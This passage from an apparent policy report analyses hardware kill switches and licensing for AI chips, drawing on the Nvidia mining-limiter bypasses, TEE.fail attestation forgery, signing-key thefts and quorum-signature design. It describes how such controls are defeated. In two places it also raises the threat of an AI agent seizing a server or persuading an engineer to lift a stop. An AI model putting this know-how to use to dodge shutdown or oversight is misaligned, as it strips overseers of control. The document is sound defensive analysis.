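In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) describes a working device that controls an AI accelerator in a similar way, although it isn't meant as an off-switch. He built it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Normally a processor starts a job by writing a series of settings into the accelerator, which runs whatever settings it receives. WADJET puts a gate between the two. A separate board approves each job by encrypting its complete settings together with a sequence number. The gate passes the settings to the accelerator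 only after checking the whole job and confirming that the number is higher than any it has accepted before.

In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that had been altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each 210-job pass through the model. If the board stopped approving jobs, the accelerator would halt after finishing those already approved.

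The gate is designed for a situation where hostile software has taken over the processor, as an AI agent might after gaining administrator rights on a server. It offers no protection against an owner who attacks the hardware, because El-Hadedy left physical attacks and fault injection out of the study. A reset erases the gate's secret key and its record of past jobs, so someone trustworthy has to control the reset. The test hardware was a small embedded device, much simpler than a data-centre chip.

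Approving every job separately allows a much faster stop than a licence that lasts for days, but the approving board has to be close by. If each approval had to come from a regulator abroad and took a tenth of a second, the 210 jobs in one pass would add 21 seconds of waiting. To avoid that delay, the regulator would have to approve many jobs in advance, and the accelerator could then keep running until it had used up those approvals.

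## How well have limits built into chips withstood attack?

No working off-switch exists in an AI chip, so nobody has attacked one yet. The closest precedent is a limit that Nvidia put on its graphics cards in 2021 to make them less attractive for mining cryptocurrency. The owners had physical access to the cards, could try any attack they liked, and stood to make money if they defeated the limit.

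### Nvidia's mining limiter

Miners were buying Nvidia's gaming graphics cards to earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which they did by having the cards repeat a calculation called hashing as fast as possible. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card (the program a computer uses to control it) would look for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the hashing speed by about half. Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards.

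According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*, Nvidia's head of communications said the card's limit on crypto performance was more than a driver setting, because a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented its removal. The card also checked that its driver and firmware carried Nvidia's signature.

Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia weakened the card's mining limiter by giving developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that Nvidia could not undo the mistake because the driver had a genuine signature that the cards accepted, had no expiry date, and had already spread. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limit, so until then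 miners had no unrestricted version to go back to. Nvidia withdrew the file and later restored the limit in driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, but miners who had kept 470.05 had little reason to install the new driver.

The leak did not remove the limit everywhere. The driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Smith also notes that a separate check on the card's connection to the computer still worked.

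Other programmers then gradually bypassed the remaining limits. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the mining program NBMiner brought limited cards up to 70% of full speed, and that for a time miners could reach 100% only by mining two currencies at once. 絵踏 (2022) reported on a Japanese hardware site that NiceHash, a mining software company, released the first full bypass on 7 May 2022. This was just over 14 months after the first limited card went on sale. The bypass raised the speed of one model, the RTX 3080 Ti, from 85–88 million hashes a second to 117 million. It did not cover two newer cards with a revised limiter, but NiceHash restored 90% of their speed twelve days later, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

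Money explains much of this effort. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day. If the limiter halved a miner's income and the electricity bill stayed the same, removing it was worth at least $2.50 a day per card, or more than $900,000 a year for a miner with 1,000 cards. The hacking group Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass unless Nvidia met its demands, and other criminals disguised malware as unlocking tools. By the time the full bypass appeared, mining had become less profitable, so the bypass was worth less to miners than it would have been a year earlier.

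An operating licence for AI chips would avoid some of the limiter's weaknesses. The limiter had to recognise one forbidden activity among many permitted ones, while a licence check stops the chip regardless of what it is computing. Much of the limiter also ran in software on the owner's computer. But Nvidia's mistake with 470.05 could easily happen again. A chip maker needs unrestricted firmware for testing, and one signed copy that gets out would unlock every chip that accepts it. The maker can reduce this risk by signing such firmware only for individually numbered test chips.

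The financial incentive would probably be stronger as well. If an AI chip earned its owner $2 an hour, keeping it running would be worth $48 a day, nearly ten times the mining profit from an RTX 3060.

### Four kinds of physical attack

The miners needed only software, but an owner who cannot find a software flaw can attack the hardware instead. Four kinds of hardware attack matter most for off-switches.

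Fault injection disturbs a chip during a security check, for example with a brief change in voltage or a laser pulse, so that the chip accepts something it should have rejected. Side-channel attacks deduce a secret from signals such as power use, without disturbing the chip's operation. In circuit editing, a specialist uses a focused ion beam, a fine beam of charged atoms, to cut or join wires inside the chip. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between two components, usually a memory module and its slot, and records or alters the signals between them.

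Ansari groups attackers by which of these attacks they have the resources to carry out. Companies trying to avoid licence costs would mostly look for weak firmware and errors in the licence check. Well-funded non-state groups could use side channels and voltage faults, with commercially available tools. Circuit editing takes a state-level semiconductor laboratory. The resources needed are falling, however. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper and that machine learning has improved side-channel attacks. Chip makers use these microscopes and ion beams to find manufacturing defects, so nobody can keep them off the market.

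Protected areas inside ordinary processors have not resisted attack well. Ansari describes the history of Intel's SGX as cautionary because researchers repeatedly broke it with side channels and fault injection. One of those attacks, Plundervolt, caused errors by lowering the processor's voltage.

### Forging a chip's report for under $1,000

SGX belongs to a family of features called confidential computing. The processor encrypts part of its memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it, and it sends a distant customer a signed report, called an attestation, to prove which software is running there. Several proposals for governing AI chips depend on the same kind of report.

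In October 2025 researchers disclosed an attack that let them forge these reports. Their paper, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), describes an interposer for DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They built it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

The processor encrypts the same data in the same way every time, so someone who watches the memory lines can recognise repeated values without breaking the cipher. The researchers used this weakness on a fully updated Intel machine to extract the key used to authenticate its attestation reports, which let them sign false reports.

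Published accounts differ on how long the attack takes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives 15. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which would be difficult for an outsider, but the server's owner already has that control.

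The attack reached Nvidia's AI chips indirectly, without extracting a key from the GPU. A protected GPU works with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that this virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. A customer therefore needs trustworthy reports from both. With forged processor reports, Chuang and colleagues could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran jobs on an unprotected GPU and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

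Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt more of the connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on the links between GPUs as well as on the link to the main processor. But the customer still relies on an Intel report combined with an Nvidia one, so a forged Intel report would presumably still help an attacker. An AI chip's own working memory is harder to reach with an interposer, because it sits inside the chip's package and has no slot for one.

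The processor makers do not intend to fix the problem on current products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its protection does not cover physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also said an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory.

This position makes sense for cloud computing, where the data centre operator keeps strangers away from the servers, but much less sense for an off-switch, which the operator itself may try to defeat.

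A stolen attestation key would not by itself defeat a chip that only checks licences, because such a chip needs no secret. But an owner could use the key to forge attestation reports. If the authoriser relied on those reports to confirm that a chip had used up its old licences, the owner could save up licences and keep running the chip long after the authoriser had decided to stop it.

Attackers can sometimes compromise a chip with software alone, without opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The researchers first exploited a flaw in how the processor decrypts its firmware, which let them run their own code on AMD's built-in security processor. Faulty access controls on the chip's fuses then let them read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key. A firmware update can repair the access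 controls but can't replace the secret, which the factory stored permanently in the fuses.

### Defences and their weak points

A glitch detector, like those in Petrie's security blocks, monitors a chip for the disturbances that fault injection causes. His blocks would also make their checks at random times, so that an attacker could not time a single disturbance to hit all of them. The detector's sensitivity is hard to set, because one that is too sensitive will stop chips that aren't under attack whenever the power supply fluctuates, while one that is too tolerant will miss gentler attacks.

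Small circuits are hard to edit. AI chips have features finer than the most common ion beams can resolve, according to Petrie, and their many layers of metal make it hard to find a particular circuit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that this complexity also makes it harder for defenders to find a malicious circuit. Better tools will gradually make editing easier, and designers cannot shrink the circuits of a finished chip in response.

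The strongest physical protection on sale is an enclosure that erases keys when it detects tampering, which FlexHEG would put around an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues, in their interim report on FlexHEG, name IBM and Private Machines as sellers of small cryptographic devices certified at level 4, the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140-3 standard. On an AI chip, the enclosure could erase a key that the chip needs to start up. Researchers have also studied ways to destroy a chip that don't rely on fuses, including burning, acid and materials that expand until the silicon shatters.

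The enclosure has to respond to a dead sensor battery as it would to an attack, because otherwise a thief could wait for the battery to run down. A chip left too long in a warehouse would therefore destroy itself. An AI chip's heat may also throw off the sensors' calibration. Putting several chips in one enclosure makes the enclosure quicker to design, but a single break-in then gives the attacker all of them.

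Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) could remove the need for a battery during storage. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between enclosures, and a PUF measures these and turns them into a cryptographic key. If somebody drills into the enclosure while the power is off, the measurements change and the chip can't produce the right key when it next starts. This protects only what the key encrypts, so the chip must be unable to work without that information. Another common kind of PUF, which measures memory cells inside a chip, doesn't protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

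The fuses that would disable a FlexHEG chip after a break-in have weak points too. Petrie and colleagues suggest small capacitors to supply the energy to blow them if the power is cut, but leave open whether an automated ion beam could repair the fuses quickly. Where a chip uses fuses to record old licences, Petrie notes that writing to some kinds takes a high voltage from outside the security block, so an attacker could stop the chip from recording anything by cutting off that voltage. In the attack on AMD's processors, the fuses worked but the circuit that controlled access to them failed.

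With component pairing, parts check one another's identity and will not work in a new combination. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. Pairing would make such conversions harder, and it would hinder a thief who wanted to separate an AI chip from the processor that enforces its limits. But a technician who replaces a failed part needs some way to pair the new one, and whoever can authorise that pairing holds another override path.

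Designers can link these defences so that each one triggers the others. An attacker then can't study them separately, but one faulty sensor can set off all of them.

### One chip or ten thousand

Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so by his standard an engineer who unlocks one chip in a laboratory has not defeated the design. Its security depends on how much work it takes to unlock each additional chip.

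| Attack | What the first success required | What each further device requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's driver 470.05 | A mistake by Nvidia | A download |
| NiceHash's bypass | About 14 months after the first limited card went on sale | A download |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 of equipment and physical access to a server | Possibly nothing, if the checker accepts reports signed with the same stolen key |
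| Extraction of AMD's secret | Two software flaws used together | Running the software again |
| Circuit editing | A semiconductor laboratory | New edits to every chip |

The need for physical access gives only limited protection. Ten thousand chips, at eight to a server, fill 1,250 servers. If attaching an interposer took 15 minutes per server, one technician could attack them all in about 313 hours, or eight working weeks. Attacking one machine could be enough, because a key taken from one trusted machine can sign reports for many others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. A checker could also refuse a key that appears to be signing reports for several machines at once.

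Ansari's view that nobody could afford to edit thousands of chips individually is convincing for ion beams, but not for every kind of physical work. The assembly lines for graphics cards show that people will make a modification in bulk when it is simple enough to teach to factory staff and the product sells for a profit.

Even a few unlocked chips can be harmful. A trained model may run on a single server with eight chips, so an owner who unlocks those eight may defeat a switch meant to stop the model.

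Replacing chips regularly helps the defender somewhat, because attackers have to start again if makers fix known flaws in each new generation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that AI chips stay in service for about three years. Attackers fully defeated the mining limiter in less than half that time, so replacement may gain defenders little time.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

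Given this record, designers have to decide how much protection to aim for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could alter it, and tamper-resistant if only some could afford to. A tamper-evident device may be quite easy to alter, but an inspector can tell quickly and cheaply that someone has altered it.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard. In his view, protection only needs to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminal groups, while tampering by states needs to leave traces that inspectors can find. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accounts for nuclear material and inspects the sites that hold it. The agency cannot disable a reactor remotely, so it relies on governments facing consequences if they are caught cheating.

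FlexHEG is more ambitious. Petrie and colleagues want chips that withstand tampering even by states, because the mechanism is supposed to replace the trusted third party that rival governments lack. They also argue that some violations could have consequences so great that nobody could reverse them or punish the offender, so learning about the tampering later would be no use.

Their aims are closer than this suggests. Petrie and colleagues admit that they do not know whether states can already open the best enclosures. They propose an easier goal, making each break-in too expensive to be worthwhile, and would add random inspections for further assurance. Ansari wants a good deal of resistance against everyone except states.

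It remains disputed whether inspectors can reach the chips in time and whether the owner cares about being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes attackers who want to avoid discovery from those who are indifferent to it. A company with a business to protect belongs in the first group, while the second includes a smuggler whose chips no inspector will ever see and a government that has openly left an agreement. A tamper-evident seal achieves nothing against either the smuggler or the government.

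Tamper evidence is harder to rely on for a kill switch than for a reporting rule. If inspectors discover in June that an owner has been under-reporting since January, they can still correct the figures. But if they find that the owner disabled the kill switch in January, it would not have worked in any emergency since then. Inspectors who have the authority can still cut the site's power or take the chips away before the next emergency.

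For registered chips in known data centres, Ansari's standard still looks like the better choice for the next few years, because engineers can probably meet it. Petrie and colleagues themselves suggest that finished H100s could be made tamper-evident, with new firmware to enforce the rules, which would be much quicker than designing new chips. For stolen or smuggled chips, only tamper resistance helps, and after the attacks of 2025 and 2026 there is little reason to expect that today's chips have enough of it. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack.

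### What inspecting a sample can show

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip to detect tampering. If an owner has altered 1% of the chips in a large fleet and inspectors examine 300 at random, the probability that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

| Share of chips altered | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance |
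|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically certain | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The number of inspections needed to detect tampering depends on the share of chips altered and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so sampling is very efficient against large-scale cheating. If someone has altered 10,000 chips out of a million, 300 inspections have a 95% chance of catching them. But someone who has altered only 1,000 has a 74% chance of escaping, and 1,000 chips could run many copies of a finished model.

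These figures assume that an inspection always reveals the alteration. If it succeeds only half the time, the chance of catching an owner who altered 1% of the chips falls from 95% to 78%. If it succeeds one time in ten, the chance is 26%. A broken seal is easy to see, but a few edited wires among 80 billion transistors are hard to find, and looking for them usually means destroying the chip. Some attacks may leave no evidence. For example, an owner could remove a memory interposer before the inspectors arrived and keep the stolen key on another computer.

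Inspections can also lead to false accusations. If a test wrongly flags one in 1,000 untampered chips, a sample of 300 such chips has a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors therefore need a second, more careful test before they accuse anybody.

Spreading inspections over the year shortens the time an altered chip can go unnoticed. If 1% of the chips have been altered, inspecting 100 every quarter gives a 63% chance of detecting the tampering at the first visit and a 98% chance by the fourth. Inspecting 400 chips once a year gives the same 98% chance, but the owner might have had a disabled switch for almost a year by then.

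Inspectors also have to choose chips at random. An owner who learns in advance which chips the inspectors want can swap in clean ones, so inspectors should pick serial numbers from a complete register when they arrive. Smuggled chips are not on the register, so even a large sample will miss them.

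## Who should hold the keys, and how can they be protected?

Inspecting chips for tampering would not reveal a stolen signing key, because an intact chip accepts licences forged with that key. If the authoriser loses the key, even intact chips stop working. A key holder can also sign an improper order, perhaps because of a bribe, a threat or a mistake.

The nearest precedents are thefts of other signing keys, from Nvidia and Microsoft.

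### The thefts at Nvidia and Microsoft

TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* quotes Nvidia as saying it learned of the intrusion on 23 February 2022. The intruders were Lapsus$, the group that threatened to publish a bypass for Nvidia's mining limiter. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that their first leak was 20 gigabytes of a claimed terabyte and included two code-signing certificates. A code-signing certificate ties a public key to a company's name, and anyone with the matching private key can sign programs that Windows will treat as the company's own.

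Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate, but ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows applied different rules to certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Researcher Bill Demirkapi pointed out that Windows still accepted these two for drivers. A few hours later, another researcher, Florian Roth, posted links to malware signed as if it were Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*.

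INCIBE's *NVIDIA suffers cybersecurity incident* (2022), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that Nvidia strengthened its network, hired specialists and alerted the authorities. These measures could not make the stolen keys useless. Administrators could set their own machines to reject the certificates, but revoking them for everyone might have broken older, genuine drivers. An expiry date helps only if the device checking the signature enforces it. The security blocks in Petrie's chip design have no clock, so they could not enforce an expiry date.

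The theft of a Microsoft signing key did more damage. In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacks, links the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft's email service admits users who present a signed token showing that they have logged in. The group signed its own tokens with the stolen key, so it needed no passwords. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

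Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the process. Staff received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. Fear of an unintended shutdown had kept an old key in service. The same could easily happen with chip licences, since a botched key change could halt every chip that depends on the key.

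The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company had told developers to check which kind of account a key was for, but the mail system's developers assumed that a shared software library did this. The consumer key therefore gave access to government mailboxes.

The State Department discovered the break-in through an alert it had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft's signing system had no record of the forged tokens because the intruders had made them elsewhere. It is still unknown how they got the key. Microsoft first said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, but in March 2024 it admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It still suspects that a staff mistake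 let the key leave the secure signing environment.

Microsoft invalidated the key in late June 2023, and the group almost immediately resumed sending deceptive emails to regain access. The company has since moved its keys for signing login tokens into HSMs and automated their replacement. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has also moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts. It has moved about 95% of the signing machines for business accounts so far, according to its *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. Chuang and colleagues attacked that kind of encryption, but they needed physical access to the server, which is hard to get in Microsoft's own buildings.

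Microsoft could revoke its key within days because its servers check tokens against a list of keys that the company controls. A chip with the public key built into its circuits has no such list, so its key can't be revoked this way.

### Protecting a single key

A hardware security module (HSM) signs without releasing the key, so an intruder who takes over the computer connected to it can't steal the key. The intruder can still send the HSM licences to sign until somebody notices. Operators can limit the harm by capping the HSM's daily signatures and requiring two people to approve any change to the cap.

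Destroying the key is as serious as stealing it, and Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen. If each copy had a 10% chance of destruction and a 1% chance of theft over the chips' lifetime, keeping three copies instead of one would lower the chance of losing them all from 10% to 0.1%, but raise the chance of a theft from 1% to about 3%. Encryption helps protect a stolen backup, provided the operator doesn't store the decryption key with it.

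Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips its own key. An authoriser for a million chips would then need at least 100 keys to ensure that one stolen key affected no more than 10,000 chips. The keys would also have to be stored in different places, because an intruder who captured one HSM holding all 100 could use every one of them. Petrie's design builds the public key into the chip's circuits, so the factory would have to alter the circuit pattern for every batch. Writing the public keys into fuses after manufacture would be easier, but somebody could then load a wrong one.

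A chip could contain a second public key for emergencies, with the matching private key kept in a safe. If fire destroyed the first private key, the authoriser could issue licences with the spare. The spare doesn't solve theft, because the thief's chips would keep accepting the first key unless they received an order to reject it, and the thief would not deliver that order. The secure processor that Petrie and colleagues propose for FlexHEG would have a real-time clock, so it could enforce an expiry date without receiving any message.

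Publishing a log of every signature would help outsiders notice misuse. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, nobody can delete an entry without being noticed. Suppose an authoriser serves 10,000 chips, each with 1,000 security blocks that need two licences a day. It should then make 20 million signatures a day. A count of 25 million would suggest that somebody was licensing another 2,500 chips, unless many chips had restarted.

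The log would not have exposed Storm-0558, however, because it records only signatures made on the official equipment. To catch forgeries, the chip would have to reject any licence that came without a signed receipt from the log. Web browsers already apply a similar rule to the certificates that identify websites. Attackers would then have to steal a second key to go undetected, but a failure of the log would eventually stop the chips from working.

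### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The signatures protecting those translations ultimately depend on a root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in HSMs at two guarded sites in the United States. Several times a year, staff and volunteers from around the world meet at one of the sites to use it. They open the safes and follow a published script while ICANN broadcasts the event. The HSM works only when several volunteers supply their smart cards, so no one can use the key alone.

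The root key signs only other keys. At each ceremony, it is used to sign the working keys for the coming months, and another organisation uses those to sign the everyday records. An authoriser for AI chips would need the same arrangement, since people at a ceremony cannot approve 23,000 licences a second. They could approve a working key every three months, and machines could use it to sign the licences. The chip would then check two signatures, one on the working key and one on the licence. It would also need a clock to check whether the working key had expired.

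Signing in advance also protects against delays. ICANN once had to postpone a ceremony because a safe would not open, and the internet kept working because the earlier signatures had not expired. During the Covid pandemic, when volunteers could not travel, ICANN signed for several quarters at once. With a kill switch, however, signing in advance means that whoever holds a working key can keep the chips running until that key expires, even if the root key's holders have changed their minds.

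ICANN also postponed the first replacement of the root key by about a year because it feared that some of the machines checking signatures did not yet have the new key. Replacing a key that millions of machines rely on is hard even for a well-run organisation, so an authoriser should practise the change on a few chips before it has to do it in a hurry.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot be armed without the right code, which the troops guarding it do not normally have. The United States first put these locks on weapons stationed in Europe, where it worried someone might seize them. The lock must prevent every unauthorised use without ever preventing an authorised one, a requirement that American weapons engineers call "always/never".

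Engineers place the lock deep inside the weapon so that anyone removing it is likely to break something essential. Petrie similarly places security transistors beside the circuits they control. Some versions of the weapon lock also disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. That would be a bad idea for a chip that receives licences over a network, because anyone who could send it invalid licences could disable it. Petrie's blocks ignore invalid licences instead.

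For decades, the American navy did not put these locks on its submarine missiles. An enemy could have kept the code from reaching a submarine by cutting its communications, so the navy instead required several crew members to act together to launch. An AI operator with unreliable communications could similarly keep a quorum of key holders at the data centre, if it trusted them not to conspire.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because a weapon is idle almost all the time and needs permission once, whereas an AI chip may need it every day for years. The chip's authoriser therefore has far more chances to stop a working machine by mistake.

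### How many signers should it take?

A quorum signature is an authorisation that is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key holders take part. Each signer can have a separate key, with the chip counting the valid signatures. This shows who signed, but the chip has to store several public keys and check several signatures for every licence. Alternatively, each signer can hold a share of one key, and together they compute a single ordinary signature without assembling the key in one place. The chip's circuits can then stay as they are, but the signature does not show who took part.

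Suppose three of five signers must sign. Over some period, an attacker has a 0.05 probability of compromising each signer, and each has a 0.02 probability of being unavailable when needed, all independently. The probability that the attacker compromises at least three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.0012. The same formula, with 0.02 and 0.98 in place of 0.05 and 0.95, gives a probability of about 0.00008 that at least three are unavailable, leaving too few to sign.

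| Signatures required | Attacker can sign | Too few signers available | Attacker can block by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.226 | 0.000000003 | 0.0000003 |
| Two of five | 0.023 | 0.0000008 | 0.00003 |
| Three of five | 0.0012 | 0.00008 | 0.0012 |
| Four of five | 0.00003 | 0.0038 | 0.023 |
| Five of five | 0.0000003 | 0.096 | 0.226 |

Requiring all five signers makes forgery almost impossible, but there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one is unavailable. An attacker who controls even one signer can also block everything by refusing to sign, and the probability that an attacker controls at least one is 0.226 (last column). Three-of-five is a good compromise under these assumptions.

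The assumption of independence matters most. If all five signers use the same HSM software, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that lets an attacker sign as all of them, the probability of forgery in the three-of-five scheme rises from 0.0012 to about 0.011. A faulty update to that software could also stop all five from signing on the same day. Using HSMs from different suppliers reduces both risks.

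Collusion has a similar effect. If two of the five signers always act together, an attacker who captures the pair needs only one more, and the probability of forgery rises to about 0.007. If three always act together, it is 0.05, the same as with a single signer. A quorum of five companies with the same parent, or five offices of one government, could therefore add almost no protection.

### Permission to run or an order to stop

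A three-of-five signing rule has opposite effects depending on what the signers approve. If three must sign a licence to keep chips running, any three refusals stop the chips once their existing allowance runs out. Under this rule, an attacker who can forge signatures can keep the chips running against the authoriser's wishes, and a shortage of signers causes a wrongful stop. If three must sign a stop order instead, any three refusals block the stop, forgery causes a wrongful stop, and a shortage of signers prevents a needed one.

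Signers' inaction therefore needs as much attention as their approval. A group of signers can shut down a licensed cluster if they stop answering, without having to persuade anyone. Since machines will sign almost all licences automatically, the human decision will usually be whether to switch the signing off.

Operators can require different numbers of signers for different orders. For example, two of five signers might be able to stop a cluster for 24 hours, while a longer stop would take four. Using the probabilities in the table, the 24-hour stop would fail for lack of available signers less than once in a million attempts. An attacker would have a 0.023 probability of being able to force a 24-hour stop but only a 0.00003 probability of being able to extend it. The rules would have to prevent the same two signers from ordering another 24-hour stop as soon as the first ended.

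The choice of signers also matters. A chip's owner loses money when the chip stops, so the owner should not count towards the quorum that licenses it. The chip maker would be a better signer, but it wants to keep its customers. A regulator may be too quick to refuse, since people will blame it for an accident but seldom for a lost week of computing. A mixed group is safer than any of them alone, as long as no single interest has a majority.

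### Silence and coercion

If communications were cut, Petrie would use long-lasting licences and deliver them by other routes. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A secure site could receive licences through the diode without risking a leak of secrets over the same link. The diode would not work with licences issued in response to a nonce, because the nonce has to leave the site first. It suits licences that simply state an expiry date, which need a trustworthy clock on the chip.

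The signers need links to one another as well. One cable cut or one cyberattack could isolate several of them, so the real chance of losing three may be well above 0.00008. They could sign a few emergency licences in advance and store them at the data centre, but someone could steal and use them.

Coercion is harder to counter. A signature made under threat is mathematically identical to a willing one. Some systems offer a duress code, a second password that seems to work but raises an alarm. This may help against a kidnapper, but it does little against a government that orders a company to sign and forbids it to say so. If three of the five signers are in one country, a single court order could compel a quorum to sign. Spreading signers across countries makes signatures harder to force, but in the licence design a hostile government can also do harm by forbidding the signers in its territory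 to sign.

A waiting period is too slow for stop orders, but it protects decisions that are not urgent. In the scheme that Petrie and colleagues describe, each firmware update can change the list of signers and the number of votes needed. Three of five signers could therefore vote the other two off the list and keep control for good. Such a change could instead require four votes, and publishing it a week before it takes effect would give the other signers time to object.

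### Who may restart the machines?

After a wrongful stop, everyone affected will want the machines running again at once, and an attacker may count on this pressure. If one engineer can lift a stop, an attacker or an AI agent can defeat the switch by persuading that engineer that the stop was a mistake. Lifting a stop should therefore require at least as strong an authorisation as ordering one.

Before restarting, the operator needs to know whether the stop order was genuine, forged or the result of a fault. A forged order means someone else can use the key, so restarting without replacing the key or disconnecting the channel risks another forged stop. If the order was genuine, the people investigating the AI system have to agree that it is safe to run. A sensible sequence is to restart a few isolated machines first, then services people urgently need, and research jobs last.

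A stop that expires after 24 hours prevents a small group from keeping servers off indefinitely. When the stop expires, the servers should not restart automatically, but their operator should regain the right to restart them. This follows the industrial rule that a reset permits a restart but does not cause one.

With licensed chips, the signers also need enough capacity to issue licences quickly. Relicensing a cluster of 100,000 chips takes 72 minutes, but would take more than three and a half hours if each licence needed three separate signatures from the same equipment. A bad firmware update could cause a longer outage, because a malfunctioning chip may be unable to install the correction. Petrie and colleagues leave open how a chip could recover from this without letting attackers restore old rules.

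### Sharing control among states

A chip that one country can turn off gives that country power over everyone who uses it. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept another state having that power. Several proposals would therefore divide the keys among governments.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would make all the latest AI chips, so they could require features such as multiparty control and remote enforcement. In Ansari's summary, multiparty control would require every party to approve a large training run cryptographically before it began. Belfield calls this "akin to distributing a veto". Petrie and colleagues are more flexible about who should set a chip's rules, with options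 ranging from its owner alone to a quorum of states.

Unanimity makes more sense for starting a training run than for keeping chips on. A state that vetoes a new run delays a project. Under a five-of-five licence, a state that refuses to sign eventually shuts down the hospitals, banks and ministries that depend on the chips in all five countries, including its own. A majority rule would prevent one state from doing this, but three states could then turn off the chips of the other two. The baseline rules in FlexHEG, which let an unlicensed chip keep doing certain permitted work, would reduce the harm in either case.

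Dividing the keys is also pointless if the chip has a backdoor. A country that designed or manufactured the chips could add its own key, while the other signers would control only the official one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how rivals might come to trust a design by examining an existing one, developing a new one together, or using redundant or adversarial designs. It also covers oversight of production.

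All of this is still at the proposal stage. In April 2026 Ansari rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of his four grades, and reported that no prototype existed. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, how much delay the approvals would add, or what should happen when a signatory does not reply. The last question is especially awkward because an attacker who cuts a signatory's connection could gain approval if silence counts as consent, or block it if silence counts as refusal.

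Engineers could test much of this without a treaty. Five organisations in different countries could jointly license a small research cluster for a year, with real outages and staged thefts, and record how often it stopped when it should not have and how often it failed to stop when it should have.

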